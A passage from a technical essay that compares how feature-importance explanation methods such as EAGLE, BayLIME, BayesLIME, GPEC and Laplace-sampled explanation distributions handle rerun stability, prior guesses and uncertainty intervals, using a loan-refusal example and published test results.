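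This score does not depend on the black box's answers, so EAGLE could choose all its perturbations before making a single query. That is closer to planning an experiment in advance than to learning from results. EAGLE also treats a repeated query as new evidence, even though the black box gives the same answer. Suppose the lender's kernel has a width of 1 and the software has queried each input once. If EAGLE chose one query at a time, it would select the applicant's own record, with both factors present, six more times before choosing anything else, and the black box would return 0.60 each time. Exact repeats are less likely with many features, and a program could forbid them.

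Chugh and colleagues prove that after t queries, the values of π(z) · zᵀVz add up to at most 2d · log(1 + t/d), or O(d log t), so the total information grows at most logarithmically with the number of queries. For 20 features, going from 500 queries to 1,000 raises this bound by about a fifth. The proof does not rely on EAGLE's selection rule, so it holds for any perturbations of length 1 or less, including random ones. The bound limits what every such method can learn, but it does not show that EAGLE learns faster.

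A further theorem concerns the error in the importances. It assumes that the black box really is a straight line plus random noise:

y = φ*·z + ε, with ε ~ N(0, σ²)

where φ* is the list of true importances. To bring the overall error below ν with probability 1 − δ, it is then enough to make a number of queries of the order of

(d + log(1/δ)) / (κν²)

The constant κ describes how evenly the perturbations cover all d features. If no perturbation is longer than 1, κ can't exceed 1/d, because each query's limited information is spread over d directions. The number of queries the guarantee requires therefore grows at least with the square of d, not in proportion to d as Chugh and colleagues conclude. They also assume even coverage rather than prove that EAGLE achieves it.

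The linear assumption matters more. No φ* fits the lender's model on all four inputs, so the best line depends on which perturbations are used to fit it. A rule that always favors the same kinds of perturbation can therefore produce the same distorted explanation on every run.

### What the tests of EAGLE measured

Chugh and colleagues explained model predictions for 50 cases from each of six datasets. The models were random forests for tabular data and neural networks for images. EAGLE started with 10 seed queries, then in each round queried the 10 highest-scoring candidates from a pool of 1,000 until it reached 500 queries. The researchers compared the five most important features across reruns using the Jaccard index, where 1 means the reruns picked the same five features.

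| Method | COMPAS | German credit | Census income | Gamma telescope | MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.772 | 0.645 | 0.669 | 0.647 | 0.733 | 0.704 |
| BayesLIME | 0.770 | 0.631 | 0.674 | 0.617 | 0.765 | 0.755 |
| BayLIME | 0.779 | 0.678 | 0.663 | 0.648 | 0.720 | 0.739 |
| GLIME | 0.635 | 0.546 | 0.559 | 0.624 | 0.519 | 0.920 |
| Tilia | 0.834 | 0.721 | 0.783 | 0.647 | 0.733 | 0.734 |
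| EAGLE | 0.802 | 0.775 | 0.822 | 0.785 | 0.861 | 0.825 |

EAGLE came first on four datasets. Tilia, which fits a small decision tree instead of a linear model, came first on COMPAS, and GLIME came first on ImageNet. On German credit, two LIME runs shared about 3.9 of their top five features on average, compared with about 4.4 for two EAGLE runs. BayesLIME did no better than LIME on the tabular datasets and slightly better on the image datasets.

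DLIME's scores make the comparison harder to trust. DLIME makes no random draws, so its reruns should agree almost perfectly, but it scored between 0.121 and 0.409 on the four tables. Either the reruns varied something besides the perturbations, or the test used a version of DLIME with random steps.

Chugh and colleagues also counted how many queries EAGLE needed to match BayesLIME at 500 queries. On D-efficiency, which measures how far the volume of uncertainty has shrunk, EAGLE needed 310 to 390, or 22% to 38% fewer. This advantage is unsurprising, because EAGLE chooses perturbations to shrink that volume. Strengthening the prior also raised D-efficiency without any extra queries. The other measure combined how well reruns agreed on the signs of the importances and on their ranking. On this measure, EAGLE usually matched BayesLIME with 60 to 240 queries, or 52% to 88% fewer.

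This is better evidence that EAGLE reliably reproduces its explanations with few queries, but neither measure compares an explanation with the black box. A test of faithfulness would need to make that comparison, for example by checking whether the importances predict the model's answers on new perturbations near the same case.

Choosing perturbations also takes time. For a COMPAS explanation with 500 queries, LIME took 0.11 seconds, EAGLE 8.16 and BayesLIME 14.56. The random forest runs so quickly that LIME could make roughly 40,000 random queries in the time EAGLE takes to make 500. A lender with a fast model is therefore better off making more random queries. Careful selection is worthwhile when each query is slow or costs money. At Zhao and colleagues' speed of five image queries a second, EAGLE would make up its eight extra seconds by saving 40 queries.

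## Can prior knowledge steady an explanation without falsifying it?

More queries make an explanation steadier but take time. BayLIME, a method by Zhao and colleagues, instead adds information from outside the queries. The analyst guesses each feature's importance, and the software combines these guesses with the query results. LIME's ridge penalty already acts like a guess of zero for every feature, and BayLIME lets the analyst replace the zeros with better-informed guesses.

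### How the guess enters the answer

For a single feature on a standardised scale, with the same kernel weight for every perturbation, BayLIME reports

μ = [λ/(λ + αwn)] · μ₀ + [αwn/(λ + αwn)] · β̂

Here μ₀ is the prior guess, β̂ is the estimate from the queries alone, μ is the reported importance, n is the number of queries, and w is their kernel weight. The reciprocal of the prior's variance, λ, measures the analyst's confidence in the guess. The reciprocal of the error variance around the fitted line, α, is larger when the line fits well, which gives the queries more weight. When the prior guess is zero, the ratio λ/α serves as LIME's penalty.

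Suppose explanations of earlier applicants suggest a prior importance of 0.10 for debt, with λ = 20, α = 1 and w = 0.8, and new queries about this applicant give an estimate of 0.40. With 100 queries, αwn is 80, so the prior gets 20% of the weight and BayLIME gives 0.34. With 5 queries, αwn is 4, so the prior gets 83% of the weight and the result is 0.15. A second run of 5 queries might give an estimate of 0.60, which would raise the result only to about 0.18. The prior thus reduces the difference between the two runs from 0.20 to 0.03. But if many more queries would give 0.40, both results are less than half of what they should be.

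The next table assumes that 0.40 is that value and that the errors are as large as α and w imply. The spread is the standard deviation between reruns.

| Queries | Spread, queries alone | Spread, BayLIME | Average BayLIME answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No estimate | 0 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 25 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.39 |

With no queries, reruns agree perfectly because BayLIME returns the prior guess every time. The first 25 queries make its explanations less consistent but more accurate.

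Even so, a mediocre guess can help. With 5 queries, BayLIME's typical total error in this example is about 0.26, against 0.50 for the queries alone. According to Zou and Liu's *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026), a guess in Bayesian regressions of this type lowers the expected squared error at every sample size if its own squared error is at most twice the prior's variance. With λ = 20, the guess can therefore be off by up to 0.32. If the right value were 0.60 instead of 0.40, the guess of 0.10 would lower the expected error only with eight queries or fewer, and raise it with more.

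### Where the guess comes from

BayLIME has three settings. Without prior knowledge, the initial guess μ₀ is zero for every feature, and the software chooses the λ and α that make the model's answers most probable. With partial knowledge, the analyst supplies μ₀ and λ, and the software fits α. With full knowledge, the analyst supplies all three, and the explanation follows directly from the formula.

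Zhao and colleagues propose three sources for the guess:

- **Similar cases.** The software averages the importances from earlier explanations of similar cases and sets λ to the number of cases. Zhao and colleagues concede that they have no rigorous rule for what counts as similar.
- **Another explanation method.** For image networks they use Grad-CAM, which computes a heat map from the network's internal gradients. They average the map over each superpixel and rescale it to match the surrogate's coefficients.
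- **Verification tools.** Their example is Neural Cleanse, which searches a network for a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the network misclassify any image containing it. The suspected pattern becomes the guess.

A lender with boosted trees could use only the first of these sources, since the other two rely on tools made for neural networks.

The choice of λ is the weakest part of the scheme. For Grad-CAM, Zhao and colleagues treat each feature map in the network's last convolutional layer as one earlier perturbation, but give it less weight because it is coarser than the picture. Inception V3 has 2,048 maps of 8 by 8 cells, and its input is 299 pixels wide, so λ = 2,048 × 8/299 = 54.8. However, the maps all come from one pass of one picture through the network, and their number is unrelated to how often Grad-CAM is right.

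A count of earlier cases can also be compared with a count of queries only when α = 1. Suppose the lender's probabilities typically differ from the line by 0.1, which makes α = 100. Then 100 queries outweigh a λ of 20 by 400 to 1, and the reported importance of debt is almost exactly 0.40. If the lender writes the same probabilities as percentages, α falls to 0.01, the guess gets 96% of the weight, and the importance drops to 11 percentage points, even though the model hasn't changed. The similarly named BayesLIME, by Slack and colleagues, avoids this problem by scaling the spread of its prior with the size of the errors, whereas BayLIME's λ is set separately from α.

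### Agreement between reruns and between kernel widths

Zhao and colleagues reran each explanation 200 times in the house-price test and measured how well the rankings agreed using Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The prior guesses came from LIME explanations of similar houses. BayLIME without a prior was indistinguishable from LIME. With an informative prior, the rankings agreed much better when n was small, and raising λ/α from 20 to 200 improved agreement further. In one setting, agreement first fell and then rose as the number of queries increased, as in the table above.

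An outside comparison by Chugh and colleagues found no such benefit. BayLIME's agreement between reruns stayed within 0.035 of LIME's on all six datasets. They don't state which prior they gave BayLIME, but one would expect this result without an informative prior.

For the kernel width, Zhao and colleagues drew 5,000 pairs of widths from a plausible range and computed, for each pair,

‖h(l₁) − h(l₂)‖ / |l₁ − l₂|

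where h(l) is the list of importances at width l. They fixed n at a large value, such as 1,000, so that sampling noise would not interfere. The median ratio was clearly lower with an informative prior, and again no better than LIME's without one.

A lower ratio isn't always an improvement. In the lender's example, a wide kernel gave debt 0.40 and a narrow one gave 0.50 because they measure different effects, and an applicant might need a specific one. A fixed prior makes that difference harder to see. Zhao and colleagues argue that the prior is independent of the kernel, but here it came from earlier LIME runs with their own kernel width. It therefore pulls every later explanation towards the result at that width, even if that width was a poor choice.

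*Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME's variants, lists fidelity and stability as separate problems, and a method can do very well on one while failing on the other. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) reports that linear surrogates often have stability scores close to the maximum of 1.0, and attributes much of this to their inflexibility. On California house prices, the linear surrogate's fidelity was 0.297, while a more flexible tree-based surrogate reached 0.960.

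### Tests of fidelity

Two further experiments did compare the explanations with the model. In the first, Zhao and colleagues removed the top-ranked parts of a picture one by one and recorded how fast the network's probability for its original label fell. They also did the reverse, adding the parts in the same order and recording how fast the probability rose. The masked-digit study of BayesLIME lacked this direct check. They tested three networks, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures for each number of queries from 50 to 500.

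With Grad-CAM as the prior, BayLIME did better than LIME and KernelSHAP on both measures, most usefully between about 100 and 400 queries. LIME caught up as the number of queries increased. Grad-CAM alone did best only when there were fewer queries than features. The extra computing time was negligible. But BayLIME had access to the network's gradients, and LIME and KernelSHAP did not. A comparison with a plain average of the Grad-CAM and LIME importances would have shown whether the Bayesian weighting adds anything beyond this extra information.

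In the second experiment, Zhao and colleagues used two traffic-sign networks with planted backdoors and 500 pictures containing the trigger. The trigger causes the misclassification, so they knew that a faithful explanation should highlight it. They measured the overlap between the highlighted area and the trigger, divided by the total area the two cover, and the average distance between them as a fraction of the picture's diagonal.

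| Measure and network | Neural Cleanse (the prior) | LIME | BayLIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, BadNet (higher is better) | 0.000 | 0.385 | 0.406 |
| Overlap, TrojanAttack | 0.150 | 0.599 | 0.637 |
| Distance, BadNet (lower is better) | 0.121 | 0.212 | 0.178 |
| Distance, TrojanAttack | 0.011 | 0.072 | 0.049 |

BayLIME has the best overlap in both networks, but by a small margin. Because the highlighted area and the trigger were the same size, the scores mean that LIME found roughly 56% of the BadNet trigger and BayLIME roughly 58%. The prior alone beats BayLIME on distance in both networks. In the BadNet row, Neural Cleanse's guess did not overlap the trigger, but it could still help because it was close by and Zhao and colleagues had blurred it to give neighbouring pixels some weight.

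In both fidelity experiments, the prior came from inspecting the network and was at least roughly right. Zhao and colleagues did not test a misleading prior.

### When the explanation shows what the explainer expected

A misleading prior is most dangerous when the model is wrong, because that is when an explanation is most needed. Several models trained on the pneumonia records had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Suppose such a model gives asthma an importance of −0.20, and a doctor, who knows that asthma is dangerous, supplies a prior guess of +0.10 with λ = 20. After 5 queries with the same α and w as before, BayLIME gives an estimate of +0.05. The model then appears to treat asthma as a danger, and the doctor doesn't see the fault. It takes 100 queries to bring the estimate to −0.14.

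*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) calls what this explanation achieves "alignment", meaning agreement with what people already know, and distinguishes it from faithfulness to the model. Some users may want alignment. *Integrating Prior Knowledge in Post-hoc Explanations* (2022) argues that users can be more confident in an explanation that agrees with their knowledge, and can learn something from one that complements it. The extra confidence is a drawback for anyone checking a model if the agreement came from the prior.

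Zhao and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and admit that a bad prior could make an explanation "consistently and robustly bad". All Bayesian methods depend on their priors in this way. They reply that a good prior must reflect how the model behaves, and that choosing one because it looks right to people is "cheating". The doctor's guess would fail that test because it describes patients rather than the model. They add that nobody can be certain a prior is good, but that a prior is evidence, and it is unwise to discard evidence without a reason.

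This is a fair defence of priors from Grad-CAM or Neural Cleanse, which examine the same network the explanation describes. It is weaker for priors from similar cases. If a lender's model applies a rule only to incomes of €2,000 or more, an applicant just below that line is similar to twenty applicants just above it, but their explanations are wrong for her. The defence also leaves the problem with the analyst, because the person who receives the explanation usually can't see the prior, let alone judge it.

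### Strong priors and false certainty

The credible interval offers little protection. In BayLIME's full setting, the 95% interval is the answer plus or minus 1.96/√(λ + αwn), so it does not widen when the guess and the queries disagree. With 5 queries and λ = 20, the interval for debt is 0.15 ± 0.40, wide enough to include 0.40. An analyst with more faith in the guess might set λ = 200. The interval then becomes 0.11 ± 0.14, and hardly any rerun would give an interval containing 0.40.

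A strong prior also spoiled BayesLIME's calibration in the test where coverage fell to 72.2%. However, that prior concerned only the size of the errors, and the prior guesses for the importances stayed at zero. Slack and colleagues recommend uninformative priors because an analyst is unlikely to know much about how the black box behaves near a particular case.

When Chugh and colleagues strengthened the zero-centred prior in EAGLE, agreement between reruns on signs and rankings improved at first. At the strongest setting, the importances had shrunk until little distinguished them, so agreement fell on three of the four tabular datasets even though the reported certainty was still rising. A strong prior with informative guesses would keep reruns in agreement because, unlike one centred on zero, it would impose its own ranking.

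### Asking a language model for the prior

Zou and Liu tested language models as a newer source of guesses. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for a prior mean and standard deviation for each coefficient in small regressions. These regressions predicted outcomes such as house prices directly from data rather than explaining a black box, but they used the same kind of Gaussian model as BayLIME.

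On 18 outside problems with 20 observations each, Gemini's guesses gave 1.7% to 7.4% lower prediction error than the best prior centred on zero in six problems, and clearly higher error, by 9% to 57%, in four. Its stated standard deviations were unreliable, with 95% ranges that contained anywhere from 10% to 100% of the true coefficients. Errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, paraphrased prompts and the two vendors' models, so the average of 20 answers was no more accurate than one. Treating those answers as independent would increase confidence in the same wrong value with each answer added. BayLIME may have the same problem when it counts similar cases, because their LIME explanations share a kernel and a way of switching features off.

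When Zou and Liu hid the feature names, both models guessed values at or near zero, so the guesses depend on what the names mean. This is the wrong kind of knowledge for explaining a black box. A language model may well associate missed payments with default, but that describes borrowers in general, and the explanation should show how one lender's model treats them. Like the doctor's guess about asthma, the language model's guess would tend to hide the cases where the lender's model has learned something odd.

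Zou and Liu also tested a safeguard that is not among BayLIME's three settings. They kept the informative guess but let the data choose λ, so a guess far from the data has less influence. In their test with randomly drawn coefficients, this cut the harm from wrong guesses, measured against a standard weak prior, to about a quarter. In the debt example with 100 queries, the fitted λ is about 13 and the answer is 0.36, whereas a fixed λ of 200 would give 0.19. With 5 queries, however, the gap between 0.10 and 0.40 could easily be chance, so the fit puts all the weight on the guess. The safeguard also does not fix the intervals. At 20 observations, Zou and Liu's 90% intervals with a fitted λ contained only 33% to 71% of the true coefficients, compared with 89% to 94% for weak or flat priors.

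A loan officer who is told only that debt has an importance of 0.15 can't know that five-sixths of the weight is on a guess. He would also need the guess, its source, and the estimate of 0.40 from the queries alone. With many features there is no single percentage for the prior's share, but the software can refit the surrogate to the same queries with every guess set to zero, without calling the black box again, and show both results side by side. If the main reason for a refusal differs between the two versions, the lender should make more queries before sending either.

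## What uncertainty do the credible intervals leave out?

An analyst can avoid the dangers of a strong prior by choosing an uninformative one and making many queries. For the woman with high debt and a short job history, BayesLIME then gives debt an importance of 0.365, with a 95% interval of ±0.010. Yet in the lender's model, high debt raises the probability of refusal by 0.30 when the job history is long and by 0.50 when it is short, and both values are far outside the interval.

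The interval is calculated correctly, but it describes the slope of the straight line that best fits the model's outputs, and that slope lies between the two effects. More queries narrow the interval however badly the line fits. Because the applicant has a short job history, paying off her debt would lower her probability of refusal by 0.50. If she took 0.365 ± 0.010 as the effect, she would feel almost certain of a figure that is more than a quarter too low.

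To find a warning, a reader has to look at BayesLIME's separate error term, whose 95% range after 400 queries is ±0.12. That range describes the line's error in estimating a single model output. A feature's effect is the difference between two outputs, so its error can be larger. The line is 0.067 too low for an applicant with both factors and 0.067 too high for one with only the short job history, so its estimate of the effect of debt is off by 0.133. The error term is also a single figure for the whole explanation, so if only two of 20 features interacted, it would not show which importances to distrust.

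Slack and colleagues prove that the importances converge to the true ones as the number of perturbations grows, but their proof assumes that the model's outputs follow a straight line plus errors that average out to zero. The lender's model doesn't follow such a line, so the importances converge to those of the best linear fit instead. In their conclusion, they acknowledge that linear fits may fail where a model is highly non-linear, and that BayesLIME and BayesSHAP can probably be deliberately manipulated in the same way as LIME and KernelSHAP.

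### When a 95% interval covers 91%

A model is misspecified when its assumed form is wrong, as the straight line is here. Misspecification can make the intervals unreliable even for readers who only want the best line. If the software explained the refusal many times, drawing fresh perturbations for each run, the 95% intervals should contain the best line's slope for debt, 0.367, in 95 runs out of 100. In the lender's example they contain it in about 91, according to a calculation that does not come from Slack and colleagues.

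The shortfall comes from how the regression averages its errors. With equal weights, the line is off by 0.067 on three of the four inputs and exact on the fourth, where neither factor is present. The squared errors are therefore 0.0044 for each of the first three inputs and zero for the fourth. BayesLIME uses their average, 0.0033, as the error variance.

The fourth input gives the regression no information about the importances, because the line passes through zero there whatever they are. Only the other three inputs can change the estimates from run to run, and their average squared error is 0.0044, so the true run-to-run variance is a third larger than BayesLIME assumes. An interval meant to extend 1.96 standard deviations on each side actually extends 1.96 × √(0.0033/0.0044), or about 1.70, which covers 91% of a normal distribution. Extra queries do not help, because the assumed and true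 variances shrink at the same rate.

Statistics has a standard repair, the robust or "sandwich" variance:

(ZᵀWZ)⁻¹ · (Σᵢ πᵢ² eᵢ² zᵢzᵢᵀ) · (ZᵀWZ)⁻¹

Here eᵢ is the line's error on perturbation i. The sandwich formula gets its name from having a middle term between two identical outer ones. The ordinary formula assumes that the middle term equals s² · ZᵀWZ. The sandwich formula calculates it from the actual errors, so each error counts according to its influence on the importances. Software can compute it from queries it has already made.

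Misspecification can make intervals too narrow, about right or too wide. If the surrogate has an intercept, it misses all four inputs by 0.05. The two formulas then agree and coverage is 95%, although the line still ignores the interaction. If the surrogate also has a kernel width of 0.5, the ordinary intervals are about 2.7 times too wide in large samples. Nearly all of s² then comes from the most distant input, so the formula overstates the errors at nearer inputs, where the line fits closely.

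Misspecification may partly explain why BayesSHAP's coverage fell short on COMPAS, at 87.9%, though Slack and colleagues did not investigate the cause. Their test treated the method's own fit to a larger sample as the truth, so an interval of 0.365 ± 0.010 would pass it.

### Explaining a model from its past decisions

An auditor may receive a file of past applications and scores but be unable to run new applications through the model. The same problem arises when a firm protects its model for security reasons or when a device must produce explanations on the spot. Ahn, Grana and colleagues (2023) studied this situation in *Uncertainty Quantification for Local Model Explanations Without Model Access*. Their test of BayesLIME is harder than the original one because they calculated the right answers independently.

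Their method finds the m past cases closest to the one being explained and fits a curved surface, usually a quadratic, to the model's outputs for them. For a numerical feature, the importance is the slope of this surface at the case being explained. For a category such as "unemployed", it is the change in output when the feature switches from a baseline category to the case's own.

The software estimates uncertainty with a version of the bootstrap. It draws a random subset of the m cases, refits the surface, records the importances, and repeats this about 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the recorded values form the interval. Unlike BayesLIME's, this interval need not be symmetrical around the estimate, and it does not depend on the assumption that the fitted surface has the right form.

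For the test, Ahn and colleagues used a formula in place of a trained model:

S = sin(a·x₁) · cos(b·x₂) · tan(1/(1 + (x₁ − x₂)²))

The inputs x₁ and x₂ range from −5 to 5, and the categories a and b each take the value 1, 2 or 3. Differentiating this formula gives the exact slope at any point. The surface is wavy and changes sharply with the categories, so no low-order polynomial fits it over a wide area.

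Any method can raise its coverage by widening its intervals, so Ahn and colleagues compared the methods' coverage at each average width. BayesLIME's coverage exceeded about 80% only when its intervals were impractically wide. The coverage of classical confidence intervals, which also assume a correct model plus random noise, began to level off at about the same point. The bootstrap intervals kept gaining coverage as they widened.

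These results are a warning about using BayesLIME on a fixed file of decisions, but weaker evidence about its ordinary use. BayesLIME was built to choose its own perturbations, which can lie as close to the case as the analyst likes, and a straight line usually fits better over a small area. Ahn and colleagues had to restrict it to the fixed data and, to compensate, let it fit higher-order polynomials, so they tested a slightly different method from the published one. They state that they did not aim to show that the bootstrap is better in general. The results also come from a single formula, chosen for its difficulty.

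The bootstrap has a related weakness, which Ahn and colleagues illustrate with a sine wave. A straight line fits a short piece of the wave well. As the neighbourhood grows to include several peaks and troughs, the best-fitting line becomes horizontal. Each subset then gives a slope near zero, and the interval narrows around that value even if the wave is steep at the point being explained.

The intervals' width also depends on the size of the subsets. On German credit data, Ahn and colleagues drew subsets of 90% of the 40 nearest cases. Two such subsets share most of their cases, so their results are bound to be similar. A simple average varies only about a third as much across subsets of this size as it would across fresh samples. Ahn and colleagues advise analysts to choose the settings that give the width they want, and they decline to compare their intervals' coverage with a stated level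 such as 95%. An auditor using the method could therefore rank features by uncertainty, but should not label the ranges "95%".

### Complicated decision boundaries

An interval can also understate uncertainty because it describes only one case. *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two patients with similar cholesterol and sodium levels who receive the same diagnosis from a model. The model's decision boundary, the line between inputs it classifies as ill and as healthy, is jagged near them, so cholesterol matters most in one patient's explanation and sodium in the other's. Each explanation may be exact, with an interval of almost zero width, but a doctor who saw only one would still be misled about how the model treats such patients.

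Their method, GPEC, treats the explanation itself as an unknown function, which takes a person's data and returns, for example, the importance of cholesterol. It estimates how well the explanations of other cases determine that function for a new case. The tool for this is a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that infers a function from its values at some points. It relies on a kernel, k(x, x′), which here is a rule for how much the explanation of one case reveals about that of another. (It is unrelated to LIME's proximity kernel.) For each feature, the uncertainty at a new case x\* is

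Var(x\*) = k(x\*, x\*) − k\*ᵀ (K + Σ)⁻¹ k\*

The first term is the uncertainty before anyone has explained any other case. The second is how much the explained cases reduce it. In the second term, k\* lists the explained cases' similarities to the new case, K holds their similarities to one another, and the diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each explanation's own error. BayesLIME or BayesSHAP can supply those variances, so GPEC adds to their intervals rather than replacing them.

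Suppose the software has explained one earlier patient, and the variance starts at 1. If the similarity is 0.9 and the earlier explanation is exact, the remaining variance is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. If that explanation has an error variance of 0.2, the remaining variance is 1 − 0.81/1.2, or about 0.33. If the explanation is exact but the similarity is only 0.5, the remaining variance is 0.75.

GPEC's kernel bases the similarity of two cases on the decision boundary near them, whereas most kernels use the distance between the cases. The software samples points on the boundary and measures the shortest path along the boundary between each pair. The path between two points is straight if the boundary is flat and longer if it winds. GPEC converts each path length d into exp(−λd), where λ sets how fast similarity falls as d grows. It then averages these values, giving more weight to points close to the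 two cases. Hill and colleagues prove that bending a boundary made of flat pieces lowers the similarity of any two cases. Uncertainty about a new case is greater when it is less similar to the cases already explained.

They tested this by simplifying the models. For boosted trees, they increased the penalty on the number of leaves, which should straighten the boundary, and recorded each method's average uncertainty estimate.

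| Dataset | GPEC, no penalty → strongest | BayesSHAP | BayesLIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 1.573 → 1.158 | 0.037 → 0.037 | 0.097 → 0.095 |
| Online shoppers | 0.209 → 0.092 | 0.031 → 0.031 | 0.098 → 0.093 |
| German credit | 2.665 → 0.250 | 0.019 → 0.018 | 0.085 → 0.045 |

The methods use different scales, so only the changes are comparable. GPEC's uncertainty fell on all three datasets. BayesSHAP's barely changed, and BayesLIME's fell noticeably only on German credit. But on handwritten digits, a penalty on the network's weights cut the uncertainty of all three methods by about two thirds, so the Bayesian intervals sometimes narrow when the model is simpler.

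GPEC is also fast once trained, taking 0.11 seconds to produce uncertainties for 100 census cases, compared with 91 seconds for BayesLIME. The 0.11 seconds excludes the earlier work of sampling the boundary and explaining the training cases. GPEC outputs only the uncertainty, so the user must still compute the explanation.

These tests show that GPEC's uncertainty estimate rises with the complexity of the boundary, as designed, but not that explanations with a high estimate are more often wrong or misleading. The variance formula uses only the similarities and the error variances, not the explanations. The estimate would therefore be high beside a jagged boundary and low beside a smooth one, whether neighbouring explanations agreed or clashed. A natural next test would be to check coverage by comparing the interval at each new case with a carefully computed explanation. GPEC also works only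 for classifiers at present, and sampling a boundary accurately is difficult.

### Would another model have given another reason?

BayesLIME, the bootstrap and GPEC all take the trained model as given. But the result of training depends partly on chance, through the random starting values and the particular records in the dataset. As with the Rashomon set, many models may predict about equally well for different reasons.

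Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe this variation with an explanation distribution. They start from a probability distribution over the model's parameters θ, the numbers that training sets. They draw many values of θ, explain the same prediction with each resulting model, and collect the explanations. Formally, if q is the distribution over parameters and h(θ) is the explanation that a model with parameters θ gives for this case, then

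P(explanation falls in A) = q({θ : h(θ) is in A})

for any set A of possible explanations. The framework accepts any explanation method and any way of obtaining q. For methods that draw random perturbations, such as LIME, the total variance of an importance φ splits into two parts:

Var(φ) = Var_θ(E[φ | θ]) + E_θ(Var[φ | θ])

The total variance in a feature's importance is the variance between models' average explanations plus the average variance between reruns on the same model. Suppose three equally plausible versions of the lender's model give debt average importances of 0.20, 0.37 and 0.54, and reruns on each have a standard deviation of 0.05. The variance between models is then 0.0193 and the variance between reruns is 0.0025, so the total standard deviation is 0.148. Unlimited queries would remove the variance between reruns, but this would lower the total standard deviation only to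 0.139. BayesLIME's intervals cover only the uncertainty from reruns, not the differences between models.

An analyst can get q in several ways. A Bayesian neural network learns a distribution over its parameters during training instead of a single value for each. A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately from different random starts. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of one network each time it runs. A firm that already has a trained network can use the Laplace approximation, which needs no retraining.

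The Laplace approximation uses the fact that training stops at or near a low point of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Around that point, the loss resembles a bowl. If it rises steeply when a parameter changes, the data determine that parameter closely. If it hardly rises, many values would have done almost as well. The method approximates the posterior by a normal distribution centred on the trained parameters θ̂:

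q(θ) = N(θ̂, H⁻¹)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at θ̂, which measures how sharply the loss curves there. For a single parameter, a curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 1/√100 = 0.1, and a curvature of 10,000 gives 0.01. The approximation covers only the region around θ̂, where training ended, so it leaves out quite different networks that might have fitted the data equally well.

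### Equally accurate networks with different reasons

*Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (Chen, Yu and Muttaqi, 2026) applies this method to a network that recognises 15 kinds of disturbance in the mains voltage. Each input is a voltage curve ten cycles long. To explain a classification, the software uses occlusion, which means setting one cycle at a time to zero and recording how much the probability of the class falls. With 100 sampled networks, one explanation takes 7,400 runs.

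The sampled networks averaged 98.16% accuracy, practically the same as the original's 98.20%. Chen and colleagues show three of them that correctly classify the same signal as a combination of flicker (a repeated fluctuation in voltage) and sag (a temporary drop). The three are about equally accurate and confident, but their explanations differ in whether they attribute the classification to the flicker, the sag or both. An engineer with only one of these networks would see one clear explanation and wouldn't know that the others give different ones.

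Researchers know exactly where the disturbance in a voltage signal is, so Chen and colleagues could check how well the original network's explanation and summaries of the 100 sampled ones located it. The fifth-percentile summary gives a moment in the signal a high score only if nearly all the sampled networks do. It placed 69.1% of its total score inside the disturbance, compared with 67.1% for the original network alone. Gains were larger for some disturbances, such as oscillatory transients (72.7% compared with 63.9%). For interruptions, where the voltage falls almost to zero, no summary did better than the original network. Occlusion works by setting parts of the signal to zero, which changes almost nothing in an interrupted stretch, so it can hardly detect the interruption.

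An explanation can match the electrical disturbance more closely without becoming more faithful to the network. Chen and colleagues also correlated each stretch's score with the drop in probability when only that stretch was blanked. The correlation was 0.220 for the original network's explanation and 0.167 for the fifth-percentile summary. On two other faithfulness measures, which remove or restore the highest-scoring parts step by step, the fifth-percentile summary did about as well as the original explanation, and the average of the sampled explanations did slightly better. Agreement between networks is therefore somewhat better evidence about the disturbance than about the network that classified it.

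The width of the explanation distribution was only a weak indicator of falling accuracy. When the researchers added noise to the signals, accuracy fell from 98.3% to 12.4% at the highest level, while the band between the 5th and 95th percentiles widened from 0.117 to 0.155. At intermediate levels, the band narrowed slightly, from 0.138 to 0.134, as accuracy fell from 50.3% to 30.0%, so an engineer who relied on the band alone would have missed that decline.

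Chen and colleagues describe the bands as having distribution-free coverage because, at each moment in the signal, a band contains the explanation from another sampled network about 90% of the time. This coverage has the same limit as the original coverage test for BayesLIME, since the new network comes from the same approximate distribution as the others. The researchers also tuned that distribution by scaling the curvature and adding a constant to it, choosing both so that the sampled networks matched the original network's accuracy and confidence on held-out data. The constant alone keeps each parameter's standard deviation below about 0.003. A different matching rule would have given wider or narrower bands.

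The choice of sampling method can reverse the result. In the Laplace study, explanations from a deep ensemble of five networks located the disturbances less accurately than those from the single original network. In the framework paper, however, Chen and colleagues found that averaging over a deep ensemble improved on a single network, although this depended on the type of disturbance. The Laplace study attributes the difference to the framework paper's smaller classifier and use of the average. Separately trained networks may rely on different parts of a signal, so a summary of what they share can be blurred.

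The CJEU requires a description of the principles "actually applied", so a refused borrower's explanation should cover only the model used in her case. The explanation distribution also covers other plausible models, and a lender that averaged over them could send her a notice that does not describe any model it has ever used. The distribution is more useful to an auditor, who may want to know whether a stated reason would survive retraining, and to a doctor or engineer who treats an explanation as a clue about the patient or the power line. A lender with boosted trees would have to retrain on resampled loan records to get this distribution, because the Laplace approximation needs a loss that varies smoothly with the parameters.

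### Using the model's uncertainty as a warning

Computing a full explanation distribution is expensive. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose a cheaper check that a firm can run before explaining anything. It uses epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from having too little relevant training data:

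U(x) = Var over m of f_m(x)

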